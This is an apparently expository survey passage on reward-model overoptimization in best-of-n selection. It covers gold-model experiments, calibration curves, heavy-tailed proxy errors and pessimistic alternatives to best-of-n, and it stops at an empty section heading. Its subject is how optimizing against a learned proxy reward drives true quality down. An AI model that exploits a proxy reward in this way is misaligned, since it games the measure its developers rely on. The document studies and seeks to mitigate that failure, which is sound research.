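A selection rule that ignores the scale of a learned reward model's scores still depends on their order. To measure how reliable that order is, researchers need a true reward to check the selected answers against.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues selected summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, and had people judge the results. They noted as an advantage that the method is "invariant to monotonic transformations". The invariance didn't help when they selected by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference. Human-judged quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with learned reward models, and then seemed to fall much faster.

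Experiments like this need a large number of human labels, because the differences in quality are small and researchers have to measure them at many values of n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a model instead of people to provide the labels.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues defined the true reward as the score from a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the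 rest.

The gold model's labels are always consistent, so these are the error-free comparisons discussed earlier, which convey only the order of the answers. Any mistakes in a proxy's order must come from its limited size, limited data or training, not from annotator error.

The researchers drew one large pool of answers per prompt and averaged over all the ways of choosing n of them, which let them measure best-of-n at many values of n without drawing new answers each time. With a pool of four and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The answer that the proxy ranks first is selected from three of these pairs, the second from two, the third from one and the last from none. The estimated true reward of best-of-2 is therefore a weighted average of the four gold scores, with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The proxy's scores affect this estimate only through the ranks.

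### A curve that rises and then falls

As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-n follows from n alone, and let R be the gain in gold score over the base model. The curve that fitted the results was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

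The number of draws, n, grows much faster than d, so the decline is spread over a huge range of n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 19 | 2.00 | 0.91 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0.00 |

With these values, a developer who stops at 19 draws gets 91% of the best possible gain with about an eighth of the computation. The gain is only slightly smaller if n is somewhat too low or a few times higher than its value at the peak.

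Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Few fitted curves in machine learning are tested on data collected after the formula was chosen. The extrapolation was smaller than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, though, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%.

Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. β fell as proxies grew, and larger proxies reached better gold scores. The researchers attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

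More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no comparably clean formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

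When a larger model, with 6 billion parameters, generated the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Rescaling the proxy changed nothing

The training labels recorded which answer won but not by how much, so the gaps between a proxy's scores did not match the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues shifted each proxy's scores to give the base model an average of zero, and multiplied them by a constant chosen to make the proxy's implied preference probabilities fit the gold model's as well as possible on held-out pairs. They remark that this "does not affect BoN at all".

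The recalibrated proxies had more meaningful units than the original ones, but they would have selected the same answers from every pool, so the gold score would have peaked at the same n and then fallen by the same amount. Recalibration changes only the proxy's own curve, and with it the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers treat that gap as a sign of how far selection has exploited the proxy, but its size depends on the proxy's units.

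In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
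| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 returns the correct answer, the sponge, but best-of-100 returns the tornado. A strictly increasing transformation of the reward could shrink the tornado's lead over the sponge from 0.66 to a millionth, or stretch it to a million, and best-of-100 would still return the tornado. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the later rows show, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

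### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

Gao and colleagues also trained the language model against the same proxies with PPO, whose updates depend on the sizes of rewards. They expected their rescaling to make no difference here either, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the overall scale of its gradients. That argument applies to multiplying the scores by a constant, but not to exponentiating them, which would change what PPO learns even though best-of-n would still select the same answers. The argument also depends on the KL penalty being zero, as it was in nearly all of these runs.

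The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This function peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The formula can't hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy appeared almost entirely as a smaller β.

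Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did for the same effect, whether good or bad. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n for best-of-n, whereas it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in the PPO runs. Changes to a model that don't affect the reward also add to the KL divergence. The researchers conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimise. OpenAI adds that best-of-n improves more per nat of KL divergence when the total divergence is small, but needs more computation than reinforcement learning when it is large.

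The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at the same average proxy reward, human judges rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO as similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the base model.

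Best-of-n had no advantage over reinforcement learning that lasted up to the peak of the true reward. It should have had a clear one if a few exaggerated scores were the main cause of overoptimization, because it uses only the order of the scores. The result is consistent with the proxy ranking responses wrongly, but it supports that explanation only indirectly, since the two methods differ in many other ways.

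In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

### How much data supports how many draws

The effect of training data, for which the 2022 experiment had no clean formula, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base model, using M comparisons, can gain at most

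σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines a limit from the KL divergence with a limit from the data. The KL divergence limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons give no information about any other answers. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m), so even a policy that always found the best of the relevant answers could gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

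The first limit also helps explain why the 2022 curve initially rises in proportion to d. If gold scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, no proxy can have an α above √2, or about 1.41.

Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable by constructing a policy that comes within a constant factor of it. They use the M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. If the labels are noisy, they rank the answers by the share of comparisons each one won. The policy then takes a random subset of up to eᴷ relevant answers and returns the one that ranks highest. This is essentially best-of-n, and it never uses the size of a score, so in this model ignoring score sizes worsens the result by at most a constant factor.

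They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. With the smallest proxy size and noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

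A line in log M fit almost as well as √(log M), at 99.0%, and slightly better when the smallest proxies learned from noisy labels. The square root was significantly better only for the two larger sizes with noise-free labels. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly than they are for the exact formula. The fit was about as good when exponential weights on the proxy scores replaced best-of-n, so using the sizes of the scores did not change how the attainable reward grew with data.

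The smaller of the two limits constrains a developer choosing n. If K is well below log(pM), more draws help and more comparisons do not. Once K passes log(pM), extra draws stop helping because the comparisons provide no further information. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM). Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times the data would justify about ten times the draws, or about three times under the more cautious √M in their construction. The attainable gain grows slowly, since doubling it means raising pM to its fourth power, for example from 100 relevant comparisons to 100 million.

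A developer can use this advice to adjust n when the amount of data changes, but not to choose a starting value, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Aouad and colleagues found the best n by looking for the peak in gold score. Without a gold model, a developer would need human judgements of the answers selected at several values of n.

The theory also predicts that gains level off, whereas the 2022 curve turns down. The proxy in the theory is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so selecting harder by it cannot lower the true reward on average. Scarce data alone therefore produces a plateau. The true reward can fall only if the proxy ranks some answers less accurately than its training data would allow, as trained neural networks evidently do.

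### What a gold model can show about human judgement

A gold model can score millions of answers easily and consistently, which makes it possible to trace the whole curve. The results show that a proxy trained on perfectly consistent labels can still rank bad answers first, but gold scores don't measure how people would have judged those answers.

In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. Anyone who knows the riddle would rank them the other way, but within the experiment this counts as a success for best-of-30,000. The gold model came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), whose reward models predicted the choices of new annotators 69.6% of the time. Some of the remaining 30% reflects disagreement among people, but some must be error. The gold model is itself a proxy, and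 selecting hard enough by its scores would presumably overoptimize it too.

These experiments cannot detect errors that the gold model and the proxies share. Gao and colleagues list such correlated errors among the reasons their results might not carry over to human preferences, and all their models belonged to the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model and proxies from different families, but they too leave tests with human preferences to future work.

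*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) suggests how much can depend on the choice of gold model. The study used preference training rather than best-of-n to teach language models to write stories, and compared two kinds of reward model. The gold model favoured one kind in seven of eight settings. A different judge, shown stories from two of those settings, agreed with the gold model in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories that earned the favoured method its peak rating began with the same line, a fault that a judge who sees one pair of stories at a time can hardly notice.

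Noise-free labels may also make best-of-n look safer than it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the 2022 results with open models and n up to 12,500. They found the decline under best-of-n hard to observe until they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated annotators with human ones. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But when GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, there was no overoptimization, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. When humans did both, overoptimization was clear, and PPO won 55.1% of comparisons with a reference model, against 50.7% for best-of-1,024. The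 simulation showed overoptimization once the researchers replaced the single prompt with 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their training labels at random. The effect was strongest with both changes, but the random flips alone also seemed to produce it.

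## Why a wrong order at the top defeats best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order in which the proxy ranks the samples, so the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured must come from that order. A formula for the expected true reward of best-of-n shows which part of the order matters.

### The calibration curve

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of base-model outputs whose proxy score lies at quantile u. The graph of Q against u is the proxy's calibration curve. A higher proxy score means a better output on average where the curve rises, and a worse one where it falls.

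Since the selected answer's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ when scores are continuous, its expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

where u runs from 0 to 1. The proxy affects V(n) only through Q. A strictly increasing transformation doesn't change quantiles, so it leaves Q and V(n) unchanged. Such a transformation can neither cause overoptimization nor cure it.

Khalaf and colleagues used this formula to study overoptimization in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and Gui and colleagues built on it in *Whether or Where?*, the source of most of the theorems below. (Its first author is Cheng Gui. Lin Gui wrote the BoNBoN paper.)

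As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, 47% of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the base model's outputs, and at n = 1,000 practically all do. For large n, about 63% of the selected answers come from the top 1/n of outputs.

### A proxy that orders 98% of pairs correctly

Suppose an output's true reward equals its quantile u under the proxy up to 0.99 and is 0 above that. The proxy's only error is to rank a worthless 1% of outputs at the top. It misorders a random pair when exactly one of the two outputs is in this 1%, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. The proxy therefore orders about 98% of pairs correctly.

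The integral gives V(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. The first factor is the win rate under the proxy reward. The second factor shrinks as n grows, because at least one draw is more likely to fall in the worthless 1%.

| n | Win rate under the proxy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.36 |
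| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |

From n = 69 onwards, best-of-n does worse than returning a random output. If the worthless 1% lay between quantiles 0.50 and 0.51 instead of at the top, it would lower the expected value of best-of-10's output by only about 0.0001, and by even less for larger n.

Capping the scores can change these results, because it creates ties. If we cap all scores at their 98th percentile and break ties at random, best-of-n with a large n picks a random output from the top 2%. Half of these outputs are worthless and half are very good, so V(n) approaches 0.49 instead of 0, which is still no better than a single random draw.

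Making worthless outputs rarer delays the decline, but less than proportionally. In this example, the best n is roughly one over the square root of their share of all outputs. If that share were 0.01% instead of 1%, the pairwise error would fall a hundredfold, to 0.02%, but the best n would rise only tenfold, to about 100.

Gui and colleagues prove that changing the calibration curve only within the top share δ of outputs changes V(n) by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. If the curve changes only in the top millionth, for example, V(1,000) changes by at most 0.1% of that range. They also prove that for every calibration curve there is another that gives almost the same V(n) up to the largest n tested, but returns to the base model's average when n is large enough. So a best-of-n curve that is still rising at n = 1,000 may not be rising at n = 10,000.

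Khalaf and colleagues produced the same kind of failure with language-model outputs. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and used a small reward model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. As n increased, the true reward of the answer selected by best-of-n rose and then fell. When the mismatch was limited to the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule, tuned on the true reward, did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

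### Best-of-n turns down only if the curve does

To find where the decline starts, we can look at what one more draw adds. A new draw changes the result only if it outscores the best of the first n. The chance that the first n all lie below quantile u while the new one lies above it is uⁿ(1 − u). The draw then gains or loses whatever change in Q lies between the old winner and the new one. Adding up these changes gives

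V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 65th draw depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 98.5th percentile.

In the worked example, Q rises steadily to 0.99 and then drops to 0. The table shows the effects of the rise and the drop separately.

| Extra draw | Gain from the rise | Loss from the drop |
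|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.1666 | 0.0098 |
| 10th | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.0037 |

The gain and loss from the tenth draw cancel exactly, which is why n = 9 and n = 10 do equally well.

Each additional draw shrinks the weight at quantile u by a factor of u, so weights near the top shrink most slowly. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, all the losses come from higher quantiles than the gains, so once the losses outweigh the gains, they continue to do so as n grows. V(n) then also has a single peak, and a developer who stops at the first draw that doesn't help has found the best n.

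Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) never has more turning points than the calibration curve Q (the shape theorem). In particular, V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. A fall in Q does not always make V(n) fall, however. With the worthless 1% in the middle of the ranking, Q drops and then recovers, but V(n) rises throughout.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is false. If the true reward is 1 between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9, 1 again above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere, then V(n) rises from 0.40 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Their proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. In practice, a developer who stopped at the first decline would choose n = 3 here and never find the good outputs at the top. Calibration curves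 with several turning points may be fairly common, because averaging over easy and hard prompts whose curves peak at different values of n can produce them.

The shape theorem also holds exactly for a finite pool of answers if we average over all the ways of choosing n of them, as the 2022 experiment did. Every turn in the measured best-of-n curve then corresponds to a turn in the average gold score plotted against proxy rank. When the gold score fell at large n, the proxy's highest-ranked answers must have been worse on average than some it ranked lower.

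If gold scores have a lower limit, the fitted curve from that experiment, d(α − βd), can't hold for arbitrarily large n. As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the very top, so the gold score must eventually level off.

### Overestimation without a decline

Best-of-n tends to pick answers whose proxy reward is too high, much as the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth (the winner's curse). But an overrated answer can still be better than the alternatives, so overestimation alone does not make the true reward fall.

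Gao and colleagues work this out for a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, the expected true reward of an output with proxy score s is

m + (s − m) · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

where m is the base model's average. When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. The proxy promises twice the gain that selection delivers, but the true reward keeps rising.

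David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who classify the ways a measure fails once people optimise it, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use it to interpret α, the coefficient that sets the initial rise in gold score. They attribute the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. A proxy might learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

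The extreme outputs that best-of-n selects are ones the base model can write but rarely does, so the proxies' training data contained few of them. The 90,000 training comparisons involved at most 180,000 answers. Best-of-60,000 makes most of its selections from the top 1/60,000 of answers to a prompt, and only about three of the training answers would be expected to rank that high, so the proxies had to extrapolate.

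### Errors that are independent of quality

Whether the calibration curve turns down can depend on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of the base model's answers are good (true reward 1), half are bad (true reward 0), and the proxy adds an independent error to the true reward. An answer that scores 10 is either a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The odds that it is good equal the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10.

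With Gaussian errors, these odds grow without limit as the score rises. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor per unit, the odds are the same at every score above 1. A Student's t distribution has a heavy tail, so the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about quality.

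| Proxy score | Good answers, Gaussian errors (standard deviation 1) | Good answers, Laplace errors (scale 1) | Good answers, Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur for any bounded true reward. As n grows, the average true reward from best-of-n approaches the maximum if the errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the base model's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base model's average, so if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best.

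They also show that independent errors are safe for every true reward exactly when the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors. For any other error distribution with a smooth enough density, there is a true reward with just two values for which the expected quality falls as the score rises.

For heavy-tailed errors, the best n can be small. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad answers, it is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values, because the best n depends largely on the shape of the tail. The size of the errors mainly affects how much best-of-n gains before it declines.

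Under Gaussian errors, best-of-n improves very slowly as n grows. If the true reward is spread evenly over a range, the shortfall from the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power.

Even if only one error in 10,000 comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest are Gaussian, the heavy-tailed errors dominate the most extreme scores. As n grows, the true quality of the sample that best-of-n selects eventually falls back to the average. If heavy-tailed errors are rarer, this happens at a larger n.

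### Errors that are larger on bad outputs

A real reward model's errors may well depend on the quality of the answer. The model might score competent answers consistently but misjudge strange or broken ones by a wide margin in either direction. In that case, even Gaussian errors can defeat best-of-n.

If the errors for the same good and bad answers have a standard deviation of 1 on good answers and 2 on bad ones, good answers still score higher on average. At a score of 1, 69% of answers are good, but this falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. The top 1.2% of answers score above 4, and only about 6% of them are good. As n grows, best-of-n returns a bad answer almost every time, whereas random choice returns a bad answer only half the time.

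The density of a Gaussian error falls with the square of its size divided by its variance, so at extreme scores a difference in variance matters far more than a difference in average score. Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of true reward has Gaussian errors with a larger variance than every other level, best-of-n converges to that level. Selection therefore still works if the best outputs have the largest errors, but it converges to the worst possible result if the worst outputs do.

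### Simulations

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 512 with nine kinds of error, three distributions of true reward, and six levels of correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They drew 20,000 sets of candidates for each of the 162 combinations. They counted a decline only if the true reward at the peak exceeded that at n = 512 by a statistically significant amount.

The main test used a true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward never declined with Gaussian or Laplace errors, but it declined at all six correlations when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually returns to the average.

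A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss after it from 0.50 to 0.30.

Twelve more simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on the true reward. When the errors were largest on the best outputs, the true reward was highest at n = 512 in all six cases. When the errors were largest on the worst outputs, the true reward declined in four of the six cases. In the worst of these four, it peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 by n = 512. Since no output has a true reward above 1.73, the final value was below −0.2, which is worse than random choice.

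In another of the four failing cases, the proxy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly (a rank accuracy of 0.828). The true reward peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.6. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the true reward had not declined significantly by n = 512, but the theory predicts that it would later.

In the main test, errors that grow only with the true reward's distance from zero did not cause a decline. The best and worst outputs then have equally large errors, so the better ones still score higher. Whether a decline occurs depends on which outputs receive most of the highest scores.

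These simulations generate errors that mostly satisfy the theorems' assumptions. They are good evidence about how soon a decline appears at practical values of n, but they can't show which kind of error real reward models make.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier found a similar division between light and heavy tails. They studied a rule that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to best-of-n when one output in n passes. When the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. When the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

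Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with training under a KL penalty, where heavy tails cause a further problem that best-of-n avoids. Suppose the chance that a base-model output has a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the share of outputs with a proxy reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. Since the other 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as good as before, the average true reward might hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

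Best-of-n can't exploit outputs with huge scores in this way, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. To make those outputs as common as one in 10,000, n would have to be about 10¹⁴.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real ones are heavy-tailed. The larger, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were so improbable under the Llama model that exploiting them would have required a large KL divergence for little reward.

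They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. Since independent light-tailed errors should not lead to overoptimization in their model, they suggest that the decline in the 2022 experiment came from a dependence between the errors and the true reward. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. For best-of-n, either explanation would make the calibration curve turn down, and the two cannot be distinguished from the gold-score curve alone.

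One of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows how little the error has to depend on the true reward for selection to fail. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds a Gaussian error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected outputs come from this mediocre group. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the better outputs within the group still tend to score higher, but in either case the average stays bounded, whereas independent errors would allow it to grow without limit.

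### Why tail weight matters to a rule that ignores score sizes

A strictly increasing transformation can turn a heavy-tailed distribution into a light-tailed one, yet it has no effect on best-of-n. This seems to contradict the claim that the weight of the tail can decide whether best-of-n fails.

The theorems about tails describe an error measured in the units of the true reward, before any ranking. In those units, the tail determines the mix of good and bad outputs at each score, and therefore at each quantile. Replacing every score in the Student's t example with its quantile spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1, which removes the tail but keeps the order. Answers that scored 10 are still good only 60% of the time, and they still rank above answers that scored 3, which are good 75% of the time. The theorem about Gaussian errors does not apply to the new scores, even though they have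 no tail, because they are no longer the true reward plus an independent error.

When answers are either good or bad, Gui and colleagues state the condition in a form that does not depend on the reward's units. The odds that an answer with a given score is good equal the base model's overall odds of a good answer multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the density of that score among good answers divided by its density among bad ones. Rescaling changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the ratio grows without limit towards the top of the ranking, the share of good answers from best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows. If the ratio approaches 1, that share returns to the base model's average, and if it approaches 0, the share falls to zero.

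The distribution of proxy scores alone does not determine this ratio. The roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues observed are reassuring about KL-penalised training on those scores, but we can infer little from them about best-of-n, because a strictly increasing transformation can make any continuous distribution of scores exactly normal without changing which sample best-of-n picks.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026), by Hsu, Lei and Chen, describes a selection method that does rely on the distribution of scores. Proxy scores range from 0 to 1, and for each prompt the method estimates a tail index from how close the top scores are to 1, then uses it to decide how cautiously to select. Replacing each score r with 1 − (1 − r)² keeps the candidates in the same order but doubles the tail index, so the method may select differently.

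It needs no labelled outcomes, whereas estimating the calibration curve requires the true reward of a sample of outputs. But when Gui and colleagues tested real reward models, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where best-of-n would fail.

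## Whether best-of-n is optimal when judged by win rate

Best-of-n can fail badly when the reward model misorders the responses it scores highest. Whether another selection rule could do better with the same reward model depends on how we measure success. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible rule when success means a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block replied that it is essentially optimal when success means a high win rate. Adam Block worked on both papers, and both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions.

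### Best-of-n judged by average true reward

Huang and colleagues measure the proxy's error by ε, the square root of its average squared difference from the true reward over the base model's outputs. They then ask how far a selection rule falls short of a target policy with a high true reward. The shortfall depends on the target's coverage C, which is how many times more likely the target is than the base model to produce a given output, averaged over the target's outputs. If a tenth of the base model's answers are correct and the target returns only those, C is 10.

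A proxy that is accurate on typical outputs can still be wrong about the outputs that a policy favours. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on a policy's outputs is at most ε√C, where C is now the coverage of that policy. For best-of-n with continuous scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the possible damage grows in proportion to ε√n. A larger n also makes it likelier that the candidates include an output as good as the target's. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

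C/n + ε√n

The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). No rule can guarantee a shortfall below about ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and a small C, the shortfalls are roughly 0.05 for best-of-n and 0.01 for an ideal rule. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n has a shortfall this large at every n. Best-of-n falls short because raising n finds better outputs, but keeping n low is its only protection against the proxy's errors.

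The gap closes if the target makes no output much more than C times as likely. The target that returns only correct answers meets this condition because it makes each of them exactly ten times as likely. A target fails it if, for example, it makes a single rare output 10,000 times as likely but still returns it only once in 10,000 answers. Such a target can have a C of about 2, yet the stronger guarantee would require at least 10,000 draws.

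### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a separate setting for each of the two jobs. It draws n answers, gives each a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm computes the λ that makes the average weight 1. Suppose three equally common answers score 0, 1 and 2, and β = 0.5. Then λ is 0.75, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, and the top answer is returned 83% of the time.

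These weights maximise the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. The penalty therefore limits C, which also bounds the damage from squared errors. With the best β, the shortfall is about ε√C, which matches the lower bound. Increasing n only brings the algorithm closer to a fixed distribution, so the guarantee does not weaken, although the true reward can still fall somewhat if a small n happened to do better than the guarantee. The weights also grow slowly with the score, which limits the number of draws needed. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, exponential weights could require about 22,000 draws, while these need about 10 times a logarithmic factor.

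The best β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know. Huang and colleagues compared pessimism, using the best β they found for each task, with best-of-n at n = 8,192. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. Pessimism did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model for Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

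That comparison favours pessimism, because best-of-n might have done better with a smaller n. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as showing that well-tuned best-of-n was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because every task had right and wrong answers, the case where their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

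### Measuring error by order

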